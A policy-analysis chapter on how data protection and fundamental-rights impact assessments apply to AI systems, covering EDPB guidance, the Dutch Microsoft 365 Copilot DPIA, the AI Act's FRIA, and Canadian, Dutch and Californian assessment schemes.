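An assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs the same four elements as an assessment of any other processing, but they are harder to write. A trained model learns its behaviour from data, so nobody can tell from its design alone how it will treat a particular person. Often one company builds the model and another uses it, and each lacks information the other has. The employment office had both problems with its scoring model. Both problems are greater with generative AI, which produces text or images and can be used for almost any purpose.

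The regulators' main joint guidance on AI models is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the request of the Irish regulator. The EDPB considers when a model is anonymous and when a company can rely on its legitimate interest to train or use one. It does not discuss DPIAs beyond calling them an important element of accountability, but its reasoning on necessity, risks and safeguards is useful in a DPIA, which covers the same topics.

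### Describing the system

The EDPB divides a model's life into a development phase, which includes collecting and preparing the training data, and a deployment phase, which begins when someone puts the model to use. The phases can have different purposes and different controllers. Between them, the descriptions should cover:

- the training data: where they came from, whom they concern and what the developer removed
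- the model: what it predicts or produces, which version is in use and who holds copies
- the inputs: what people enter, and what the system fetches by itself, such as files or web pages
- the outputs: scores, texts and any record that the system keeps of them
- the logic of decisions: what happens to a person after a given output, and who can change that.

Controllers can easily overlook the system's logic. The employment office knows which data go into the score, but its DPIA should also explain which facts affect the score most and how low the score must be before caseworkers usually offer a place. If the vendor cannot explain which facts matter most, the office can change one fact at a time in the files of fictional jobseekers and record how the score changes.

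The model itself may contain personal data. The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data is insignificant, both for someone who analyses the model directly and for someone who only sends it questions. The controller has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If the model fails this test, the description should cover every copy of it and the people who can query it. The EDPB accepts that a model open to the public may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use.

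### The developer's DPIA and the deployer's

When the developer and the deployer are separate controllers, each may need a DPIA.

| Element | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Sources of the training data, how the model learned, known limits | Purpose of this use, people affected, inputs, what follows from an output |
| Necessity and proportionality | Whether the model could learn as well from less personal data, or none | Whether the model does better here than simpler methods, and by enough to justify the intrusion |
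| Risks | Unexpected collection, unrepresentative data, personal data that others can recover | Wrong or unequal results, over-reliance, leaks through inputs and outputs |
| Measures | Cleaning the data, tests against attacks, documentation | Tests on its own population, human review, limits on use, monitoring |

One company can be both a controller and a processor. If the employment office's vendor trained its product on old records from other offices for its own business, it would be the controller for that training. When it scores this office's jobseekers, it is only a processor. If it then used their records to improve the product for other customers, it would again be acting for its own purposes, which the contract forbids.

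The EDPB also expects the deployer to assess whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, looking at the source of the data and any finding by a regulator or court. The assessment should be more detailed where the deployment is riskier. The deployer has a practical reason to check too, because a regulator can order the erasure of a dataset or even the model.

Some developers now offer customers a partly completed DPIA. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), written for public bodies, broadly follows the Irish regulator's sample form and leaves customers responsible for meeting their legal duties. Such a document can save a town council weeks of work describing the processing, but the council must still set out its own purpose and assess the effects on its residents.

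### Does the model work, and does it need personal data?

A developer's accuracy figure rarely settles whether the processing is necessary, because the developer measured it on other people and perhaps for another task. The deployer needs to test the system on its own cases against a simpler method, as in the office's comparison of its model with three questions. A tool that summarises case notes might be compared with a caseworker who reads the file. The office would count the minutes saved, subtract the minutes spent checking summaries, and record how often the summaries omit or invent something important.

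It remains unsettled whether a controller may reject a less intrusive alternative because it works less well, and the EDPB's opinion contains support for both answers. In the main text, the EDPB refers to less intrusive alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In a footnote, it quotes an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who considered it enough for the alternative "to be able to perform adequately" in the 2008 *Huber* case on a German register of foreign nationals.

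The employment office's model is only two percentage points better than its three questions. The three questions surely perform adequately, so the model is unnecessary on the Advocate General's test. The Court was more lenient in *Huber* and accepted a central register if it let the authorities apply the law more effectively. The Court's judgment outweighs the Advocate General's opinion, so the model can probably pass as necessary, but the office should record which standard it applied.

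Developers also have to justify the personal data in their training sets. According to the EDPB, processing personal data is unnecessary if the developer could achieve the purpose with a model that does not involve them, and regulators should look closely at the volume of data used. Some developers of language models can replace names and email addresses with invented ones, since a model can learn how people write without data on who wrote what. The office's vendor needs records of real careers and their outcomes, but not names. It can also test whether it needs all the records by training the model on a quarter of them. If the accuracy barely changes, the other three quarters were unnecessary.

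The EDPB accepts that a controller may process personal data to avoid bias and errors if it clearly states this as part of the purpose and cannot do it with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. The office's test of errors by sex fits this description.

### Risks that come with a model

The EDPB asks regulators to distinguish between people whose data trained the model and people on whom it is later used. Deployers tend to think only of the second group.

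A model can be accurate on average and much worse for one group. In a well-known American example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The employment office's error with care leave is similar, because its records also measured something slightly different from what it wanted to know.

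A language model can attribute an invented article or a crime to a real person. The statement is personal data even though it is false, and it reads as fluently as a true one. Under recital 75, the harm could be to the person's reputation or job prospects.

**Recoverable training data.** Someone may be able to extract a person's details from a model, or find out that a person's record was in the training set. If the set contained only people with large debts, being in it would reveal that the person had large debts. The EDPB cites *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. About 17% of the responses they tested contained personal details the model had memorised.

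That model is long out of date, but later ones also memorise. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered at least 70% of the first Harry Potter novel, almost word for word, from three of four commercial models. A famous novel is far easier to extract than one person's address because it appears many times in training data. A controller therefore cannot use either figure as a likelihood in its DPIA. It needs to test its own model, and the EDPB warns that withstanding known attacks does not show that a model can resist others.

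**Over-reliance.** People may accept an output without checking it, as the caseworkers did in the office's trial. The risk probably grows as a system improves, because staff who rarely find mistakes have less reason to look for them.

Some effects appear only after launch. Suppose the vendor retrains the office's model every year on the latest outcomes. Jobseekers with low scores get counselling, and some find work because of it. Because the new training data includes these successes, the retrained model gives similar jobseekers higher scores, and they no longer get counselling. The EDPB also mentions that large-scale data collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves, which is also hard to measure in advance. For such risks, the first DPIA can only contain a provisional rating and a date for checking it.

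### French and UK guidance on AI

France's CNIL and the UK's ICO both have guidance on DPIAs for AI. In its 2024 guidance, part of a series for developers, the CNIL presumes that a DPIA is necessary whenever a system classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act involves personal data. The risks it lists include discrimination, invented content about real people, the extraction of training data, and staff who cannot depart from the system's suggestion without harming their own position.

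The ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, revised in March 2023, is more useful for an organisation that applies AI to its customers or citizens. According to the ICO, using AI will require a DPIA in the vast majority of cases. The DPIA should explain the system's margins of error where they may affect fairness, and how much people are involved in the decisions. The ICO also suggests writing two versions, one for specialists and one in plainer language. It placed the guidance under review in 2025, after Parliament changed the UK's rules on automated decisions.

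The employment office would find the ICO's questions about error and human involvement more useful, while its vendor would benefit more from the CNIL's advice on training data. Neither regulator gives a measured likelihood for any of these risks, so the controller has to find its own evidence.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

Among the common measures, testing by group has the best evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital software's bias by comparing patients with equal scores, then worked with its manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Testing by group finds errors only in groups that someone thought to compare, and it helps only if the developer can then change the model.

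Human review is much more popular than the evidence justifies. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight expected of them. A DPIA should therefore not lower a risk rating simply because a person makes the final decision. The employment office's planned trial with deliberately wrong scores would show how well its own staff catch errors.

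The quality of the review can also determine whether the processing is lawful. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding about a contract. Article 22 of the GDPR allows such decisions only on narrow grounds. If the office's caseworkers kept following nearly every score, Article 22 would probably apply even though they were free to disagree.

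Filters stop some personal data from entering or leaving a system. They probably work better against accidents than against a determined attacker. The version of ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues tested rarely repeated its training data in ordinary use, but they still extracted thousands of passages of that data. A filter can also block too much, for example when a doctor needs a summary that mentions a patient's sexuality.

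A limit on data use reduces risk only as far as it is enforced. If the employment office removes addresses from the scoring file, the model cannot reveal them, however it fails. A rule telling staff not to paste addresses into a chatbot works only if every employee always follows it. A DPIA might list both measures as "data minimisation", but removing the addresses deserves a much lower residual risk rating.

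Monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. The controller should name what it will measure, how bad a result must be before it intervenes, and who can switch the system off. Complaints alone are a poor measure, because a jobseeker who was never offered counselling does not know that the score was wrong.

### The Dutch DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Few DPIAs of generative AI are public, and fewer still have public revisions. The Dutch government's assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot is public in both its original and revised forms. Copilot is an assistant that writes and summarises text in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The paid version also draws on the organisation's own emails and documents.

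SLM Rijk, the office that negotiates with large software suppliers for the Dutch state, commissioned the DPIA. In December 2024 it reported four high risks and advised that public bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR, though small, controlled pilots could continue (*M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA*, 2024). SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, advised its members not to permit Copilot, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025).

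The table gives the reasons from *IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a summary by the Dutch municipalities' security service (Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, IBD), and the ratings after SURF's September 2025 update.

| Risk | Why it was high in December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot see the data held about them | Microsoft's replies to requests were incomplete and hard to understand | Low |
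| Copilot produces wrong or incomplete personal data | Users may not notice, and Microsoft did not share its accuracy measurements | Medium |
| Nobody outside knows what Microsoft collects about use | Microsoft had not documented the types of data | Low |
| Someone could re-identify people in stored usage data | Microsoft could keep the data for over ten years in some cases | Medium |

Three of the four risks came from Microsoft's secrecy about its own processing rather than from the language model. The customers could not write an adequate description of the processing, so they could not properly assess its risks. The DPIA therefore advised against using Copilot until Microsoft supplied the missing facts. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst narrowed this advice to uses that involve personal data. It saw little or no risk in asking Copilot for a text about a local event.

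Only the accuracy risk is specific to AI. The assessors thought that Copilot's chatbot format encouraged misplaced trust, and that a standard warning under each answer was too weak. Municipalities also tend to keep outdated documents, which Copilot can present as current. In one test for the 2025 update, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but cited the same article from the test files as the source for each. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes this test and the interception of network traffic, which revealed that Copilot sent Microsoft 208 types of usage event.

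Microsoft's response was stronger on documentation and storage than on accuracy. It explained the gaps in its replies to access requests, and by September 2025 it was keeping usage data for 18 months. When the Dutch asked for data on accuracy, Holeček, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, offered only to share "insights" into its practices by April 2025 and to discuss how much detail to give.

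Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), carried out for SURF, is cautious about the lower ratings because some of Microsoft's measures were insufficient or impossible to verify, and because the low risks are low only if each institution takes the recommended steps. These include blocking access to the Bing search engine, writing a policy on generative AI and checking the quality of work that staff produce with Copilot. Microsoft had also promised interface changes that would prompt users to check answers, but it had not yet introduced them, and PPC Land reports that their details were confidential.

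The accuracy rating therefore fell from high to medium while an important measure was still only planned. Privacy Company acknowledged that the rating could rise again. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that SLM Rijk and SURF reassessed Copilot in May 2026 and left both remaining risks at medium. Kimmijser works for Microsoft, which maintains that Copilot complies with the GDPR and that users should review its output.

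Microsoft added a safeguard to Copilot, a "Workplace Harms" filter meant to stop it from judging employees on the basis of their messages. By September 2025, Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers could not adjust it. The 2026 template includes an assessment of how effective each measure is, which a controller cannot make without knowing what the filter blocks.

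The case is good evidence that a DPIA can change a product, since Microsoft shortened a storage period and documented its data after the findings. Getting these changes took about nine months, even for a buyer with the weight of a national government. DPIAs can also be long. The 2025 update has 217 pages. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, 2026), a DPIA by two Danish state agencies for their government's use of Copilot, has 245. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Yacomine, 2024), the ICO's first draft for its own staff, has 169.

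### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will give some deployers a legal right to information that the Dutch had to negotiate for. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in recruitment, education and public services. Article 13 requires the provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, means of human oversight and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. Article 26(9) requires the deployer to use this information in its DPIA.

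The employment office's score probably counts as high-risk, since it helps a public authority decide who receives a service. The vendor would then have to disclose much of what the office had to secure by contract. The words "where appropriate" give the vendor some discretion over disclosing error rates by group, so the office should keep its contract clause. The information also describes the system as the vendor tested it, so the office would still need to run its own tests.

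These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Council was due to approve the change on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Some deployers will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

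The delay does not affect the GDPR. A controller that launches a high-risk system before December 2027 still needs a complete DPIA. Until Article 13 applies, it has to rely on its contract and the processor's existing duty to assist.

### When nobody knows the uses in advance

Article 13 of the AI Act helps the buyer of a general assistant only if the assistant counts as a high-risk system. Such tools are also hard to assess in a DPIA, because a purpose such as "helping staff with their work" is too vague for a necessity test.

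The EDPB accepts that developers may not know a model's eventual uses while they are training it. It still expects them to give some detail about the purpose, such as the type of model, its expected functions, and whether they will use it internally, sell it or release it for research. The CNIL similarly accepts that the developer of a general-purpose system may be able to assess only the development phase. This is reasonable, but it leaves the most difficult questions to deployers, who know least about the model.

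The deployer can divide the task. A general DPIA covers what is the same for every use, such as the supplier, storage, security and access rights, and a shorter assessment then covers each use that involves personal data. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* points health organisations in this direction, noting that the risk varies with the intended use and that they may want separate DPIAs. If the employment office bought an assistant of this kind, it might begin with three uses:

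| Use | Personal data | Main risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a notice about a job fair | None | Factual mistakes | Allow |
| Summarise a jobseeker's file before an interview | Detailed, perhaps including health | An invented or missing fact changes the advice | Test against caseworkers' own summaries first |
| Rank jobseekers for counselling | Everything on file | Scoring that nobody has tested for errors or bias | Block |

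The third use shows why the office needs the list. A caseworker could paste 20 files into the assistant and ask who most needs help. The office would then have a second scoring system that had undergone none of the tests it required for the first.

A list alone does not prevent misuse, though, because staff can type anything into a general assistant, and a busy caseworker may not see the difference between summarising files and ranking them. The office can make the rule harder to break by not giving the assistant access to the jobseeker register. The Dutch DPIA includes a similar measure, withholding Copilot licences from accounts with access to sensitive data such as personnel files. This also takes the tool away from people who might benefit most from it.

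The office could instead allow access and inspect a sample of the conversations to see which uses have emerged since the launch. Each new use would be a reason to review the DPIA. But the office would then be reading what employees wrote, so it would have to add the inspections to the description and consult staff representatives about them.

Suppliers can change the uses as well. If an update lets the assistant send emails or alter records without waiting for a caseworker, an error in a summary could end up in someone's file before anyone has read the summary. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of such changes, and the office should keep new functions switched off until it has assessed them.

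## Can the same elements serve for assessing algorithms in general?

An algorithm can harm people without processing any personal data, and the GDPR then requires no DPIA. Governments have developed broader schemes, which often go by the name of algorithmic impact assessments. Most contain something like the DPIA's four elements, although they demand very different amounts of work under each. Four are worth comparing with the DPIA:

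- The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires of some organisations that use high-risk AI.
- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire for federal departments.
- The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a discussion guide for public bodies that researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021.
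- California's privacy risk assessments, which regulations in force since January 2026 require of larger businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant privacy risk.

| Scheme | Description | Necessity and proportionality | Risks | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Processing and its purposes | Both required | Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Measures against the risks and to show compliance |
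| FRIA | Process, period and frequency of use, people affected | Neither required | Specific harms to the people and groups affected | Human oversight, response if harm occurs, complaints |
| Canada | Project, system, algorithm, decision and data | Reasons for automation | Scored questions on rights, health, economic interests and the environment | Scored questions on consultation, data quality, fairness and privacy |
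| Netherlands | Aim, values, data, algorithm and use of the results | Both, for each right affected | How seriously the algorithm interferes with each right | Human control, monitoring, ways to soften the interference |
| California | Purpose, data, retention and recipients | Minimum data needed; benefits against privacy risks | Negative effects on consumers' privacy | Safeguards |

They also differ in who checks the work.

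| Scheme | Who writes it | Who reviews it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA | Controller | DPO; the regulator if the risk stays high or if it asks | No duty |
| FRIA | Organisation using the system | A regulator receives it but need not approve it | Public bodies enter a summary in an EU database |
| Canada | Department using the system | Outside experts, from the second of four impact levels | Yes, with the review or a summary of it |
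| Netherlands | Mixed team in the public body | Nobody in particular | No general duty |
| California | Business, including staff who work on the processing | A manager with a say in the decision; the regulator if it asks | No duty |

### Who needs a FRIA, and what goes into it

Fewer organisations need a FRIA than a DPIA. The FRIA duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses high-risk AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt. A private company that uses AI to sort job applications therefore needs no FRIA, but it will almost certainly need a DPIA.

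The text of Article 27, as reproduced in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, lists six items:

- (a) the process in which the organisation will use the system
- (b) how long and how often it will use the system
- (c) the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- (e) how it will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use
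- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints.

The organisation must finish the FRIA before it first uses the system and update it if any item in it changes. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment. It then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act in its country. This is an improvement on the DPIA, which regulators rarely see.

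### No test of necessity

None of the six items in a FRIA covers necessity or proportionality, so an organisation can complete one without showing that its system achieves its purpose or comparing the system with alternatives.

The employment office could describe its scoring process, list the groups affected, explain that caseworkers can override the score, and open a complaints desk. Its FRIA would then be complete, even if the model were no better than random selection. The office might never discover that it could place almost as many people well by asking three questions on a form.

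A reader also could not judge proportionality, because the office would have to say who might be harmed but not what it hoped to gain. Item (f) covers only the response once a risk has materialised, whereas a DPIA contains measures to reduce risks beforehand. An office that avoided the harm by choosing a simpler tool would have no obvious place to record that choice.

The gap matters less where the GDPR applies, because the organisation still has to assess necessity in its DPIA. Most of the high-risk uses that trigger a FRIA involve decisions about individuals, so they nearly always involve personal data. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires public bodies to meet both tests.

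A legal test is easy to skip when nobody has to write it down. The DPIA's test also concerns the processing of data, which is sometimes only a small part of the problem. If a benefits office replaced its counter staff with an AI system that decides claims through a chat window, the system might use no more data than the staff did and easily pass the DPIA's test, while people who cannot read or type would lose access to the service.

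A public body can fill the gap itself. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Law and Technology, argues that Article 27 is only a minimum standard, so authorities may carry out a deeper assessment or decide not to use AI at all. A vendor that lost a sale might complain that the extra scrutiny obstructs trade within the EU, but the article compares such decisions to national rules on how shops sell goods, which EU law generally leaves alone if they treat all sellers equally. The comparison is persuasive for a buyer's own choices, but it would be harder to defend if a member state demanded extra tests of the product itself, because the AI Act fully harmonises the duties of providers.

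### Reusing an existing DPIA

Under the original wording, still on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, the FRIA “shall complement” the DPIA, which left it unclear how much an organisation had to write twice. An amending regulation, separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal on the GDPR, settled the point. Under the new text, published by the Council of the European Union, an organisation may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

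The employment office could reuse much of its DPIA, but it would still have some work to do.

| Item | Already in the DPIA | Still to add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | Every stage from registration to the caseworker's decision | Nothing |
| (b) Period and frequency | One score per person, at registration | The date on which the office will stop using the model or renew it |
| (c) People and groups | 60,000 registrants, including women returning from care leave | Groups not yet compared, such as people with disabilities |
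| (d) Risks of harm | Three rated risks | Harms unrelated to data, and the limits that the vendor discloses |
| (e) Human oversight | Recorded reasons and power to override | A check against the vendor's instructions |
| (f) If harm occurs | A return to the three questions if the tests fail | A complaints procedure and someone to run it |

To compare people with and without disabilities, the office needs disability data, which the GDPR restricts. The amending regulation also broadened the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, so the office may now find this comparison easier to justify.

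Copying the risks from the DPIA into the form is safer than cross-referring to them. The office has to send the authority its completed form, but Article 27 does not say that it must attach the DPIA. If the form refers to "section 4 of the DPIA" for every risk, the authority might receive a FRIA that doesn't describe any risks.

### The official FRIA form

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the AI Act, published a draft form for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026, with an explanatory notice. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the form. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Organisations had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer for a trial of the draft on one of their own systems.

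The form will be compulsory once it is final, unlike the EDPB's DPIA template. The Commission also plans an online version. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, so organisations should have some months to practise. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), so the final form will probably have no test of necessity either, unless the consultation changes that.

Public authorities that want more guidance can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European civil society organisation ECNL and Denmark's national human rights body, the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide sets out a five-phase method based on international human rights standards and includes a questionnaire.

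### Canada: an assessment with a score

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The client can be a company, and the system need not use personal data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, last updated its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* in May 2026. The tool has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on measures to reduce it, worth up to 77.

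The department divides its risk score by 169 to find its impact level, after deducting 15% from the score if it earned at least 80% of the points for measures. Up to 25% is level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything above that is level IV (very high impact).

Suppose a Canadian employment office scored 92 risk points, or 54%, which puts it at level III. If it earned 62 of the 77 points for measures, it would just pass the 80% mark, and its risk score would fall to about 78, or 46%, which is level II. With 61 points for measures, it would stay at level III.

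Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, and a department's deputy head must approve a level III system. Neither rule applies at level II, so a difference of one point could decide whether a computer may refuse someone a service without a human looking at the case.

Fixed scoring still has an advantage over the DPIA, because two departments that give the same answers get the same level, and that level automatically determines their duties. A DPIA team chooses its own scales and threshold, as the employment office did.

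But the points also build in some odd judgements:

- Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about the effects on people and the environment only 52. A system with no points for data could not reach level IV, however severe its effects, because the other areas add up to 114 points, or 67%.
- Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points for measures. A department could consult nobody, earn all the other 67 points, and still qualify for the 15% deduction.
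- A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For a question about risk, this treats ignorance as safety. The Article 29 Working Party took the opposite approach, recommending a DPIA in cases of doubt.

The early versions also lacked anything like a necessity test. A Government of Canada consultation document for the third review of the directive noted that departments did not have to justify their use of AI in relation to a programme's needs and goals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed questions on the reasons for automation, which the current tool includes. The department gives its rationale, the expected benefits to clients and to itself, and the expected performance against its targets. This is less than a DPIA requires, because the assessment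 determines a level of impact without deciding whether the system should exist.

### Outside review in Canada

Canada goes furthest beyond the DPIA by requiring a peer review before launch for systems at level II or above. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends experts from outside the department and allows one to three months for their work. Level II and III systems need at least one expert, and level IV systems need at least two, who produce separate reports.

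The reviewers check the department's answers against its documents. If they find a discrepancy that could change the impact level, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. It does not have to accept the reviewers' recommendations, but the guide encourages it to publish a response.

Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review. The guide also warns that departments reviewing each other's work could look biased. The same concern applies to small European councils whose DPOs exchange DPIA reviews, though a friendly review is still better than no review.

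Enforcement is weaker. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat oversees compliance, so the government supervises itself, and the directive provides for internal sanctions rather than fines. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that a senior official sign a summary of how each system meets the requirements, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. The current tool refers to a reporting rule with the same number as the proposed one, so the Secretariat appears to have adopted at least part of the proposal.

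### The Dutch and Californian assessments

The Dutch guide comes closest to a full necessity test. A team that includes, for example, a lawyer, a data scientist and the project's manager works through four parts. The first three cover the reasons for using an algorithm, the data and the algorithm itself, and how staff will use the results. In the fourth, for each fundamental right, the team identifies the relevant law and the seriousness of the interference, then considers whether the algorithm is effective, whether a less intrusive alternative exists, and whether the benefit justifies the interference.

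The guide covers algorithms that use no personal data, and rights that a DPIA team might not think of. The employment office might notice Article 29 of the EU Charter, the right of access to a free placement service. Its weakness is that the result depends on who takes part. It has no scores and no required reviewer, and most public bodies do not have to use it, although the Dutch House of Representatives called in 2022 for it to become compulsory.

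California's scheme is closer to the DPIA in scope. It applies to for-profit businesses and only to personal information. A business must carry out an assessment if it sells such information, processes sensitive data or uses automated technology for significant decisions. The regulations bar businesses from stating the purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services", a phrase much like the employment office's poor description. They also count benefits to the business along with benefits to consumers and the public, a question the EDPB left open in its draft template.

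The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. However, the business does the weighing and could give its own revenue too much weight. From April 2028 businesses must report each year how many assessments they have done, with a signed statement, and must hand over full reports if the regulator asks. This gives the regulator a list to sample from, which European data protection authorities lack.

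### What the DPIA model offers

The first advantage of the DPIA is its legal trigger, which applies in every sector and is backed by fines. The Dutch guide has no legal force, the Canadian directive binds only federal departments, and the FRIA applies only to uses on a list. A list is clearer, but legislators have to update it when new uses appear.

A DPIA also has a fixed minimum content that includes an assessment of necessity, so an organisation can write this part badly but cannot claim that the law did not require it. The other two advantages are advice from a DPO, whose independence the law protects, and consultation with a regulator, which must respond within a deadline if the risk stays high. Article 27 of the AI Act does not require independent advice for a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), or set a deadline for the authority that receives it to answer.

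These strengths are more impressive in the law than in practice, because many organisations start their DPIAs late and rarely consult a regulator. The same strengths could still serve as a framework for assessing other algorithms if legislators closed five gaps.

### What the DPIA model lacks

**Systems without personal data.** A city might use road sensors to predict which streets need repair. If it put fewer sensors in poor districts, their roads would decay even though the software worked as designed. The GDPR requires no DPIA for this because no personal data is processed. The city would not need a FRIA either, since this kind of road maintenance is not among the uses that trigger one. Canada's directive probably would not apply, because a repair schedule is not a decision about a client. Of the four schemes, only the Dutch one would fit.

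**Harms to groups and society.** A DPIA team can assess group harms, as the employment office did for women returning from care leave. But the legal wording concerns risks to individuals, so the team may overlook effects that no single person would notice. If every employer in a region used the same hiring software, one error could shut the same applicants out of every job there. Each employer's DPIA would show only a small part of the problem. The FRIA covers groups explicitly, and Canada's questions extend to communities and ecosystems, but both assess one organisation's system at a time.

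**Publication.** Controllers do not have to publish a DPIA. The AI Act will require public authorities to enter a summary of the FRIA, and of any DPIA for the same system, in an EU database, but most entries on policing and migration will not be public. Canada requires more, since departments must publish the full results.

Publication alone does not give people a way to object, though. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries in Canada's register of federal AI systems, which the government first released in November 2025. Departments use 86% of the systems internally, mostly for efficiency. The entries describe what each system can do but tend to leave out the judgement that staff exercise, the training they need and the uncertainty in the results. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers “visibility without contestability”. The register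 is separate from the Algorithmic Impact Assessments, so the finding does not apply directly to them, but it suggests that an EU database of short summaries could have the same fault.

**Participation.** The GDPR requires controllers to seek data subjects' views only "where appropriate". The AI Act is weaker, since it mentions involving affected groups only in a recital, as an option.

**Outside audit.** Nobody has to check whether a DPIA is accurate. EU law already has a model for such checks in the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society and pay for an independent audit every year. An annual audit would be too expensive for a town council, so Canada's single review before launch is a more realistic model.

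### Can an assessment explain a decision?

Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic impact assessments under the GDPR*, propose using DPIAs to explain automated decisions to the people concerned. The GDPR gives individuals rights, such as access to information about an automated decision, and imposes duties on organisations, such as carrying out a DPIA. Kaminski and Malgieri argue that the DPIA can connect these rights and duties, because the analysis behind it can supply explanations at several levels.

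For the employment office, the general level would be how the model works, what it is for and how accurate it is. The group level would be how often it misses women who have returned from care leave compared with other people. The individual level would be why one jobseeker got a high score. That person might learn that the score depended mainly on an unbroken work history, and then see from the group figures that the office's records count care leave as work. The jobseeker would need both explanations to find the error.

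The proposal requires little extra work, since a good DPIA already contains the first two levels. But it depends on the controller sharing them. A company that fears legal claims may write a more cautious DPIA if it expects customers to read it. Writing a separate public version, as the ICO suggests for AI systems, would reduce this problem but would let the company choose what to leave out.

### How organisations blunt assessments

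Selbst (2021) is more sceptical of companies in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Selbst says impact assessments have two aims, to make developers think about social effects before they build a system and to create records from which the public and regulators can learn. Companies are likely to weaken the first aim because they have to interpret a vague duty. They will tend to do so in ways that suit their existing habits, such as avoiding liability or treating a social problem as an engineering task, so the assessment changes nothing about how they work.

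The evidence on DPIAs fits this account, particularly the finding that many professionals judge an assessment by whether the form is complete. Selbst still sees value in assessments, because the second aim can succeed where the first fails. Even a defensive document records which tests a company ran and which options it considered, and legislators can use that record to write better rules.

That benefit requires somebody to collect the documents. DPIAs mostly stay in the controller's files, so the GDPR has produced very little of this learning. FRIAs could produce more, since every completed form goes to an authority. If the authorities publish what they find in the first few hundred, even mediocre FRIAs would be useful.

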